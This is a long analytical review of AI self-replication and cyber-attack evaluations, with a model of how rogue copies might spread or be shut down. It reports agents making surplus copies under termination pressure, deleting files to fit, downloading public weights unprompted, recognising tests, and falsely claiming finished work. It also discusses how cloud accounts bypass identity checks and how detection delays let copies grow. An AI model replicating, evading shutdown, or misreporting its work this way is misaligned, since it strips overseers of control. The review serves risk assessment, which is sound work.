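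Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested replication from start to finish. They gave 32 models the same general-purpose software and told each one to copy itself to another container. Each model had ten attempts. An attempt counted as a success if the copy was running separately and answered a greeting. Eleven models succeeded at least once, and the two best, a Mistral model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, succeeded seven times. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times.

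The prompt gave the agents login details and the address of a service that would allocate the second machine, so they did not have to find or break into it. The researchers had built this service on their own network as a simplified version of Google's cloud login. Each agent's project folder also held the scripts for starting the model, but the researchers had left some necessary packages off the installation list so that the agent would have to notice what was missing.

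These conditions matter when Pan and colleagues compare their results with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested stronger models and judged the risk of replication to be minimal. They suspect that the companies failed to draw out their models' full abilities, though they say the companies published too little about their set-ups for anyone to be sure. They may well be right, but the tasks also differed. OpenAI's included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, whereas Pan and colleagues supplied a passkey. A weaker model can do better on an easier task even if the stronger model was tested well.

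The same difference helps explain why Uuk and colleagues found that the two studies they had, the Fudan test by Pan and colleagues and RepliBench, pointed in opposite directions. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", the lowest grade on their scale, but the studies conflict less than that rating suggests. Most of what proved hard in RepliBench, including identity checks and protected weights, was missing from the Fudan test. The studies do seem to disagree about installing a working copy, but even there the Fudan agents had start-up scripts, while some RepliBench tasks required a deployment from scratch.

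In Palisade's 2026 study, models had to break into a computer before replicating. The table includes one of the four Qwen models that Air and colleagues tested. It gives each model's success rate both excluding and including refusals.

| Model | Released | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
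| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The Claude and GPT agents installed a Qwen model's weights rather than their own, while Qwen3.6-27B copied itself. Air and colleagues describe it as matching GPT-5.4, and the percentages do match, but the samples are small. By the method the researchers use for their error bars, 12 successes in 36 runs are consistent with a true rate of about 20% to 50%. The two models also ran in different software, and the Qwen agent could hand the copying to a second agent, while GPT-5.4 had to do everything in one session.

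The jump from 6% to 81% within nine months is too large to be noise. The step-by-step counts show that Claude got better at handling a very large transfer (about 119 gigabytes) and setting up the software to run the model, rather than much better at hacking. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but copied the weights across in only eight. Opus 4.5 copied the weights in 32 of its 37 runs but had a responding copy in just six.

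That is progress in an ability that replication needs. But every Claude model tested broke in easily, so the study cannot measure how much better the newer models would be against a harder target. It may also overstate how hard copying will be in future. The payload was large because good open-weight models were large, and Air and colleagues point out that capable models are shrinking.

### A trend line for a simplified task

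The longest series of results comes from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Success rates on the institute's self-replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute ran each model ten times on each task and plotted the best result so far. If the tasks stayed the same, the rise shows that models got much better at them.

The institute calls these tasks "simplified" versions of replication. It warns that its results are not a forecast and that its evaluations do not capture everything that will determine real-world impact. It also thinks it may generally underestimate what models can do. According to a UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the early signs of autonomy appear "only in controlled experiments", and the institute had seen no model try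 to replicate spontaneously. The series covers models released up to October 2025, so it leaves out those that did best in Palisade's test.

These numbers, from GPT-4 near the bottom to Opus 4.6 at 81%, do not form a single trend. The 60% is for a set of simplified tasks, Pan and colleagues' 70% is for copying to a machine that the agent was free to use, and the 81% includes a break-in but no theft of the model's own weights. The studies also handled refusals differently. Kinniment and colleagues overrode them, and Air and colleagues dropped them from the count. The AI Security Institute reported that some RepliBench agents noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or claimed to have finished when they had done nothing, and it warned that such behavior could distort measurements of ability.

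### What the testers supplied and left out

| Test | What testers supplied | What they simulated | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | Most accounts, including cloud access | The phishing target's replies | Stealing weights; one continuous run |
| AI Security Institute, RepliBench | A separate set-up for each task | Payment, cloud and verification services; people who might give money | One continuous run |
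| Pan and colleagues | Login details, a suitable machine, start-up scripts | A cloud provider's login service | Earning money; breaking in |
| Air and colleagues | The target's address and suitable hardware | A network of separate computers, in most runs | Defensive layers; finding targets; earning money |

Palisade's test left out defenses that a company would normally have, such as limits on repeated requests and software that detects intruders. Its targets also stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them, so a real attacker would usually need extra steps. Air and colleagues acknowledge these differences. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the processors a large model needs, which their agents never had to do. Only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable processors.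 The researchers also ran the procedure on rented machines on three continents, where copies went on to attack further targets, but they had prepared those targets too.

One of the fixed conditions, the time limit, works against the agent. Pan and colleagues stopped each run after two hours at most (40 minutes for smaller models), to represent the time before a supervisor notices that an AI is escaping. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. By that figure, the Fudan agents had far less time than a real intruder would often get, although their target was much easier.

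The Fudan researchers also tested one of their Qwen models with obstacles on the second machine. They removed software it needed, blocked the network ports it would use, or left too little disk space. The agent still copied itself, in one case by deleting files already on the machine, so its success didn't depend on one particular configuration. But the obstacles were all passive. Nobody reacted when files disappeared, whereas an administrator who saw that happen on a company server might react quickly.

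Simulated services also hold fixed the rules of the institutions they imitate. A mock cloud provider always requires the verification its designers chose, but real providers can tighten their rules after an incident or loosen them to win customers. This matters most when someone uses a failed task as evidence of safety.

### Why failing a step may not rule out the whole

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks one of the several abilities it would need to replicate. The AI Security Institute designed RepliBench partly to support such arguments. The institute states that, under its model of replication, AI models that can't perform all the tasks probably can't replicate. It does not claim that a model that passes every task could combine the tasks to replicate.

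In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley set out several premises the argument needs. Evaluators must have thought of every relevant way the system could cause harm. The test tasks must be valid stand-ins, so that a system unable to do the test task could not do the dangerous one either. And the evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability. They want regulators to make developers state and justify these assumptions, and to halt development if the developers can't.

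*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a strong example of a test that missed a model's full ability. In a published test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one class of software flaws. When other researchers put the same model in better software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A developer who had relied on the 5% result would have badly underestimated the model.

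For misuse, they think the premises can sometimes be defended, because the evaluators only have to be better than human attackers at finding what the model can do. But they see no good way, at present, to justify the premises for an AI acting for itself, because it might use abilities no human has discovered and find routes no human would take.

Only the premise about stand-ins depends on the world. We can describe a route to replication by the set of abilities it requires, and write R(w) for the set of all routes open in world w. A model can replicate in w if, for at least one route in R(w), it has every ability that route requires. So its failure at an ability c rules out replication in w only if every route in R(w) requires c.

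Suppose an agent has only two ways to replicate. It can earn money, pass an identity check, rent a server and install itself there, or it can break into a server that has suitable processors and install itself there. A model that fails every identity check can still use the second route if it is good enough at hacking and can reach such a server. If owners secured all of those servers, the model would need to pass an identity check to replicate, and the same failing score would again be evidence of safety.

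A fault tree joins conditions with "and" when all of them must be met, and with "or" when any one is enough. Obtaining computing power is an "and" condition for replication, because a copy has to run on something. Passing an identity check is an "or" condition, because it is one of several ways to obtain that computing power. Conditions higher up the tree are safer to call necessary but harder to test directly, because testers have to pick particular ways of meeting them.

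Kinniment and colleagues relied on a looser version of the argument. They were fairly confident that an agent able to replicate in messy real conditions could solve most or all of their 12 tasks. One task was to count the dogs in a picture. Replication doesn't require this skill, so the task served as a sign of general competence, on the assumption that an agent able to replicate could also do easier things. That assumption is often fair for people, but AI systems can be very good at one task and poor at another that looks easier.

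Barnett and Thiergart go too far if they mean that failures are never much evidence. An agent that fails nearly every step, as the 2023 agents did, would need an improbable number of alternative routes. But if a model fails only a few tasks, the case for its safety depends entirely on whether those tasks are unavoidable. The best model on RepliBench in 2025 was somewhere in between. It did not get above 50% on five of the 20 task families, or on 11 of them in their hardest variants.

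### Identity checks when agents have accounts

RepliBench's identity check represented the "Know Your Customer" procedures that financial firms use to confirm a client's identity. Every model failed the check, so the AI Security Institute inferred that a rogue agent would have great difficulty using the traditional financial system without human help. The institute expected scores to improve as image generators improved.

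An agent that scores zero on the test can still rent a server if a company gives it a cloud account and a budget for managing the company's software. A person passed the identity check when the company opened the account, so the agent doesn't have to pass one. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets, which is a move toward this kind of access. The institute expected the agent's human helpers to be accomplices, but they may be ordinary customers.

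A runaway agent that uses an account somebody else pays for avoids the identity check, but the owner can see unfamiliar machines on the bill and close the account. The agent therefore has to conceal its spending or move elsewhere before anyone looks. How hard that is depends on how carefully companies review their cloud bills and what spending limits they set when they issue the account. Someone relying on the failed identity check would instead need evidence about these things, most of which has nothing to do with the model.

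### Stealing weights that anyone can download

RepliBench also tests whether models can steal model weights, and models struggled with the more realistic protections. This is reassuring for a company whose weights exist only on its own servers. Claude, for example, cannot copy itself without extracting its weights, however well it does at everything else.

An open-weight model that fails to copy its weights from the first machine may still be able to replicate, because it can download them elsewhere. In some of the Palisade runs, agents worked out that the Qwen model was public and downloaded its weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, instead of copying them. Nobody had suggested this. Guarding the files on the first machine would not have stopped those agents.

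A closed model's weights can become available without any change to the model, because its developer may publish them or thieves may steal and leak them. Kinniment and colleagues anticipated this in 2023 when they left weight theft out of their definition of replication. They wanted the threshold to be useful even if the weights had already leaked, since an agent's skill at stealing them would then be irrelevant. A model that can do everything except get its own weights out therefore meets their definition but lacks one of the abilities RepliBench requires. RepliBench's list is the right standard while the weights are still secure, and the 2023 definition is right once they have leaked.

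According to outside data in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the gap between the best closed and open models had narrowed to between four and eight months. Good security can keep a particular model's weights private for much longer, which helps a great deal if that model may have dangerous aims. But it delays the broader risk, that any agent with that level of ability could spread on its own, only until a comparable model is free to download.

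## Experiments that keep the model and change its surroundings

Most replication tests put several models through one set of conditions. To find out how much the conditions matter, researchers have to keep the model the same and change something around it, such as its task, the person working with it or the defenses it faces. A few experiments from 2025 and 2026 did this or came close. The changes affected what the model chose to do in some experiments and what it could achieve in others.

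### Making too many copies

Pan and colleagues and the Palisade researchers told their agents to replicate, but *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had no such instruction. The agents ran as online services on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with shared software that starts, stops and counts copies of a program. An agent could start another copy of itself with one ordinary command, so the researchers mainly wanted to know when it would do so and how many copies it would make. They tested each of 21 models (counting some twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning) ten times in each of two situations.

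In the load-balancing task, requests arrived faster than the agent could handle them, and it had to bring the load back to a healthy level, for which three copies were enough. In the termination task, an automated process kept shutting down the agent's copies to save resources, and the agent had to keep its service available. Adding copies to the shrinking group worked only briefly, so the agent had to set up a separate group that the process did not shut down.

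The table gives results for four of the models, with load balancing before the arrow and termination after it.

| Model | Runs with at least one copy | Runs with more copies than needed | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% → 100% | 0% → 90% | 100% → 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% → 70% | 0% → 70% | 100% → 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 100% → 80% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
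| o4-mini | 90% → 100% | 60% → 30% | 90% → 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in every run of both tasks, so a test of its ability to do so would give the same score for each. But it never made too many copies in the first task, and did so in nine of ten runs in the second. Qwen-2.5-72B made too many copies less often in the second task than in the first. Ranking the two models by their restraint in the first task would therefore give the wrong order for the second. Ten runs is a small sample, but differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

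It is less clear why the agents made more copies than needed. Zhang and colleagues point to survival pressure, but the termination task differed in other ways too. It was harder, and the researchers changed the definition of "more than needed" to mean needless extra groups of copies. The agent also had orders to keep the service running while something kept deleting it, and a cautious human engineer might well start some spare copies in that situation. The agent passed the task by setting up a separate group of copies, which the researchers call an escape.

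In one recorded run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a working replacement, found that the original group was still shrinking, apparently interpreted this as a sign that it had failed, and created another replacement. This looks like confusion about whether the job was finished, which is poor evidence of a drive to survive, though it could still cause problems on a real cluster.

In a cleaner comparison, the researchers kept the load-balancing task and changed only the instructions. They told four models not to consume or interfere with any cluster resources, and in a further version they added that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in nine runs out of ten under the original instructions, in two under the prohibition, and in three under the prohibition and threat together. The prohibition clearly had an effect, but one extra run with the threat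 is far too little to support the researchers' conclusion that o4-mini tends to disregard constraints when its own survival is at stake.

Zhang and colleagues also write that the Claude models obeyed the prohibition perfectly. Their table shows this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which stopped copying altogether, but Claude Sonnet 4 went on copying itself in every run. (It may have seen no other way to do what it had been told, because the prompt still required it to bring the load down.)

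Reasoning made a smaller difference. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B made too many copies in eight load-balancing runs instead of ten, and the smaller Qwen3-8B did so in five instead of seven. For the termination task, Qwen3-32B's results with and without reasoning are swapped between two of the paper's tables, so it is unclear whether reasoning helped.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), version 1.5 of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's technical report, presents the termination task as a new scenario. The two papers share several authors, and their termination results match row for row, so they report one experiment, which should count once. The report's change log lists a jump in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's "Operation Recovery rate" from 0% to 70% under threat. This appears to be the overuse rate, which has the same initials.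 The model's task completion rate fell from 100% to 70%.

These experiments measure propensity much more than capability. The agents already had permission to start copies, and for closed models such as Claude a copy was only the agent software, which still called the company's servers to run the model. No agent had to steal weights or break into anything. The results show that a model's restraint in one task can be a bad guide to its restraint in another, which illustrates Sharkey and colleagues' point that testers would need to sample many settings to establish a propensity.

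A model's belief about whether it is being tested is also part of its setting. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it thinks it is in a test and in 60% when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognizes the sandbox in 80% of runs, the testers will measure 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%, a third of the rate they would see in real use. Recognition can also distort comparisons between settings. If a staged shutdown looks more contrived than a burst of web traffic, a model may behave differently in the two tasks partly because it recognizes one as a test more often. This problem also affects tests of ability, because a model that recognizes a test can refuse, as some RepliBench agents did, or do badly on purpose.

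### The same models in inexperienced hands

Many harms would require a person to do the physical work, so a model's capacity to cause them depends partly on that person. By 2025 the best language models were outscoring experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. The trial concerns misuse by people, not AI takeover, but it is an unusually direct test of how well benchmark scores predict results in a real setting.

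The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked alone, without protocols or training in the techniques, in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off.

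Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The group with language models also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps monitored. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the models made no difference, but the large advantage that the benchmark scores might have led people to expect did not appear.

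This was partly because the models often gave wrong answers on the task that required sequence analysis, and partly because much of the work depends on manual skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial measures marginal risk because its control group shows what people could do without the models. Its result is specific to novices using mid-2025 models, and might be different with better models or more experienced users. Repeating the benchmarks would not show how different, because they don't test novices working in a laboratory.

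### An attacker with and without opposition

Palisade's agents broke into machines that nobody was defending. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing what defenders change. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people, and now AI agents, practice attacks. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 attack two such networks for an hour at a time, collecting "flags", which are files planted on the machines as proof that an attacker got in. They then repeated the attacks with the same attacking model, starting access and time limit, but with other AI agents defending the networks.

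| Defense | Flags taken, 6-machine network | Flags taken, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One AI defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine |
| An AI defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One AI defender in control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The model's score on the small network fell from the maximum to zero, although the model itself had not changed. On the large network, a single defender guarding one machine made little difference, because the attacker used an identical flaw on another machine. The paper still reports a 33% success rate for one of these lone defenders, but that is the share of flags the attacker failed to take, and it failed to take the same number when there was no defender.

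The complete victories need qualification too. On the large network, the defenders won by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which would halt a company's own business. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues scored the defenders on flags, not on whether the servers remained usable, so the zeros probably overstate what a defender could achieve on a network that people need to use. The main results table also gives only one figure for each arrangement, with no measure of variation between attempts.

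Results on two professional training ranges were more mixed. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines when unopposed and none when an AI defended them. In a corporate scenario, the defender slowed the attack by a factor of three and reduced the number of captured machines by 45%. The researchers then tried a smaller model, alias2-mini, as the defender in the corporate scenario. It spotted the attacker ten times faster than the larger model had, but it failed to change the passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defense. "Defended" evidently covers a wide range of conditions, and the quality of the defender can matter as much as its presence. (Many of the authors work for Alias Robotics or for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the professional ranges, so they have a commercial interest in AI-defended ranges.)

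Alias2-mini also gives the study's best evidence that access matters. It captured no flags as an attacker on any network in the first set, but it did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 when defending two of those networks. The defenders had administrator passwords and knew the network's layout, while the attacker had to discover everything for itself. This access let a weak model hold off a much stronger one. In a takeover, the same advantage could work against people, because an AI that already administers a company's machines would need far less skill to misuse them than an intruder would.

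Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect AI-defended ranges to remain hard as models improve, because attackers and defenders will draw on the same advances. Their experiment can't show this, since it used one attacking model at one point in time. The forecast also depends on defenders adopting new models as fast as attackers do.

### Harder networks with nobody watching

AISI, the institute behind RepliBench, has run the best-known series of such ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that it thinks would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the range, in three of its ten attempts. In May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model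 finished it in six of ten. With so few attempts, the rise could be due to chance, but the newer checkpoint also finished a second range that no model had completed before.

That comparison used the same range with different models, so it measures progress in the models. The institute did vary one feature of the setting, the amount of text a model could process during an attack. Performance kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the institute expected more tokens to improve it further. A score on this range therefore also depends on how much computing the attacker can pay for.

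The conditions were easy in other ways. The models began with access to the network, faced no active defenders or defensive software, and lost nothing by setting off alarms. AISI concluded that it couldn't say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The ranges still had these gaps when AISI described them in July.

By December the institute had added some of the defenses that its April range lacked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The April range's lack of defenses is therefore no longer a reason to expect that hardening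 a network and installing protective software will be enough to stop the best models.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains, however, that the Zero Energy network had no security operations center (a team that monitors a network for intruders) and no human or AI that responded to the attack. Its machines had only automated protection. The testers had also disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of Windows' protections for stored credentials. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

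Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. Because organizations differ so much, the result is worrying for a firm with decent software and no one on duty at night, but it is much weaker evidence of risk to a bank with a full-time security team.

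*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of ranges associated with the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, provides some evidence on detection. In its tests, published in June, frontier systems could alter their attacks to get past a machine's defenses, but they left warning signals, and their results varied widely from run to run. The Astra results suggest that the best models have since become more reliable, at least on one network. Somebody would have to read the warning signals in time to stop an attack, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours.

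### Varying access and defense together

No experiment has yet tested one model at several levels of access and several levels of defense, in every combination. In such an experiment, the agent might start outside the network, inside it without a login, with an ordinary employee's account, or with an administrator's account. It might face no defense, automated protection, an AI defender, or a staffed security team. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues varied the defense but not the attacker's access. AISI plans to vary access in future Zero Energy runs by starting them both outside and inside the network.

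Testing combinations of access and defenses matters because a defense's effectiveness may depend on the attacker's access. Suppose a security team cuts an outside attacker's success rate from 50% to 5%, but cuts the success rate of an agent with an administrator's account only from 100% to 90%, because the agent's actions look like normal work. A company that looked only at the results for outside attackers might overestimate the team's protection and give an AI agent broad access to its systems.

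Four levels of each factor would make 16 combinations, and ten runs of each combination would make 160 runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per successful run on Zero Energy, computing would cost about $27,000. The security team would probably cost more, since the 40 runs against it would take about 616 hours at 15.4 hours each. Even then, ten runs per combination would reveal only large differences, because five successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 24% to 76%.

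The agents would not need internet access, because Zero Energy ran without it. Keeping them offline would avoid a repeat of the August incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes that incident, after which the institute tightened internet access and began monitoring its tests live. Testers could also keep a copy of the model and rerun it a year later against that year's defenses. Any change in its success rate beyond the normal variation between runs would then come from the defenses.

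## What lies between passing a replication test and a takeover

An agent that copies itself to a second machine in a sandbox has completed one early step in a much longer process. In November 2024 METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, named one version of that process "rogue replication". Air and colleagues summarize METR's threat model as treating AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. A high score on a replication test makes some parts of that threat more credible but has no bearing on others.

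### From escape to harm at scale

The process starts with a model's escape or theft and ends with large-scale harm. Each step requires the model to have certain abilities and depends on an assumption about the world, usually that it will be much like today's.

| Step | What the model must be able to do | What must be true of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Escape or theft | Extract its own weights, unless someone does it for the model | The developer's security has gaps, or somebody publishes the weights |
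| Income | Run scams or do paid work online | Victims, customers and payment firms don't catch on |
| Hardware | Break into servers, or rent and set up machines | Enough suitable machines are open to attack, or for rent without strict checks |
| Resistance to shutdown | Hide, spread out and recover after losing copies | Authorities are slow, divided or unable to find the machines |
| Harm at scale | Plan and coordinate large operations | Important systems are vulnerable, and nobody stands in the way with much stronger AI |

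Palisade's test measured part of the hardware step, and RepliBench covered parts of the first four. Neither measured anything in the right-hand column.

A model whose weights are public needs no skill for the first step. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes it as very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a computing cluster that nobody monitors. If only a small group had obtained the weights, authorities might still stop them from spreading further, but would find it extremely hard to verify that nobody had made another copy.

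The income a copy needs depends on its size. Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100, an Nvidia data-center processor, at $1 to $2 an hour. The smallest Qwen model in their study runs on one, so it would have to earn $24 to $48 a day. Frontier models are much bigger. Researchers debating this threat online guessed that one might take up five terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 63 of Nvidia's newer H100 processors. At the H100 rents that Air and colleagues give, a single copy would cost $1.4 million to $2.2 million a year, and a fleet of 10,000 H100s would cost $220 million to $350 million. Petty fraud could cover the rent for a small copy, but the fleet would need the revenue of a large criminal enterprise.

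The same researchers disagreed about whether agents could be stopped from acquiring hardware. A skeptic thought it would be hard to stop agents from committing crimes for money but fairly easy to stop them from spending the money on computing power, especially as a larger operation is easier to spot. Another replied that agents could hire people to buy gaming processors in shops, or set up fake AI startups to order better ones. Someone else reported renting 24 H100s without any identity check, though that is only an anecdote.

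The participant who thought rogue agents would be hard to eradicate also expected that the world could keep them away from most processors. He added that the agents' position would probably worsen as manufacturers and governments handled new processors more carefully. An agent that rents its hardware also has to match what legitimate businesses would pay for the same machines, and those businesses may use them more profitably. An agent that steals machines avoids this problem until the owner notices.

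### Whether anyone could shut the copies down

The fourth step depends heavily on where the AI systems are running. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting them down is relatively straightforward if they are confined to data centers, but it is unclear whether anyone could do it if they have spread across personal computers. The paper suggests research into last resorts such as cutting off parts of the electrical grid.

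The research organization RAND has studied similar measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and the release of specialized AI tools against the rogue system. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

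Some of the difficulty is legal and organizational. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when agents from many organizations operate in an open environment, no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across all of it. An organization might believe it had retired its agents while copies kept running elsewhere, and it would still be answerable for what the copies did.

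*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible. For the costly cases, the paper proposes containing the AI by denying it the infrastructure it depends on, then removing the threat before restoring service. If service were restored without removing the threat, an adversarial system could restart from dormant copies it had left on scattered devices.

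His most severe measures include shutting down power supplies, which would itself cause enormous harm and could affect life-support equipment. So he recommends preparing food supplies, medicine and backup power, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect to survive it. How hard a given model is to stop could therefore depend on how much food and backup power a country has. He also thinks these preparations would deter an AI that weighs its chances, because they would make a takeover harder to plan.

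All this planning is for an event that has not happened, and most of it assumes a very capable opponent. Present systems may be much easier to stop. In a pilot assessment quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR judged that agents from February and March 2026 could not have kept a large rogue deployment running against a company's high-priority effort to shut it down. METR warned that this could change quickly. Its judgment also applies to a company searching its own systems, where staff have access to the machines and one management can order them switched off.

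### How one score can mean either growth or extinction

A population of copies grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists use the same condition for infections. The calculation below is the author's illustration, not a published estimate. The number of new copies per copy is

R = (T/t) × s × p,

where

- T is the time until someone removes a copy,
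- t is the time each attempt takes,
- s is the chance that an attempt finds a suitable machine, meaning one that is reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough, and
- p is the success rate measured in the sandbox.

Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself most reliably in the Palisade study, gives p = 0.33. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so t = 1 hour is slightly cautious. For T, Air and colleagues cited a median detection time of ten days, from a 2024 report by Google's security firm Mandiant. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the median at 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and at 122 days for espionage cases.

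Nobody has measured s, so the table shows how large it would have to be for the population to grow. The last column replaces 33% with a stricter measure of success, explained below.

| Time until removal (T) | Smallest s for growth if p = 33% | Smallest s for growth if p = 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | About 51% | Growth is impossible |
| 14 days | About 0.9% | About 5% |
| 122 days | About 0.1% | About 0.6% |

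Suppose one attempt in 20 finds a suitable machine. If each copy lasts 14 days before removal, it makes about 5.5 more, and the population grows. If each copy lasts six hours, it makes about 0.1 more, and the population dies out. The model and its score of 33% are the same in both cases.

Every term in this formula has a problem, starting with the score. Palisade's targets were undefended, so p would probably be lower against real companies. The score also counts any copy that answers requests, even if it never attacks anything. When Air and colleagues required an agent to start the next attack as well, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 2 of 32 runs and a smaller one in 1 of 16, about 6% each. Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain of three attacks on rented machines, but one chain isn't enough to estimate a rate. At a 6% success rate, removing each copy within six hours would stop the spread even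 if every machine were suitable.

T could be longer or shorter than Mandiant's figure. That figure is the time until someone detects an intruder, and removing the intruder takes longer. It also excludes intrusions that nobody ever found. But an agent that runs a language model on a stolen server keeps expensive processors busy, and the owner may notice that sooner than they would notice a spy reading email.

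A median is also the wrong average to use, because R depends on the mean. Suppose defenders remove nine copies out of ten after six hours but miss the tenth for 14 days. The median is then six hours, but the mean is 39 hours, and the population grows if s is above about 8%. Nearly nine-tenths of the new copies come from the few that defenders missed. A defense that works well at most companies may therefore do little to stop the spread.

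The value of s would fall during an outbreak as copies use up the easiest targets and owners repair flaws after hearing about the attacks. If each copy starts out making 5.5 more copies, growth stops when about 82% of the suitable machines have been taken over or repaired, provided nothing else changes. New flaws and newly installed machines would push s back up.

Repeated attempts also matter. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an AI worm that researchers released from one machine into an isolated network. Individual attacks were still unreliable, but the surviving copies could keep attacking difficult targets until they compromised one. Each failure also gives defenders another chance to notice the attack, so p and T can't really vary independently.

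The formula also charges a full hour for every machine the agent looks at, including those it could reject within a minute. If checking a machine takes u hours, an agent spends u/s hours on average to find a suitable one and t hours attacking it, so

R = p × T / (t + u/s).

If each check takes one minute, growth requires s to be above about 1.7% when T is six hours, rather than the 51% given by the first formula, and above only about 0.015% when T is 14 days. Fast scanning makes the agent far more dangerous than that formula suggests, but the conclusion still depends on how long the defenders take. At s = 1%, R is about 0.7 if they take six hours and about 42 if they take 14 days. Palisade's test gave the agent its target's address, so it provides no estimate of u or s.

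### Why growth is still not takeover

Even if R stayed above 1 for months, the result might be many small AI models on stolen servers. Each would have the abilities of a model anyone can download, and all of them would depend on people to keep the electricity on and replace broken hardware. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to function worldwide: data centers, networks, power, production and robots. A worm that runs on other people's servers uses data centers, networks and power that it doesn't control, and it has no production or robots.

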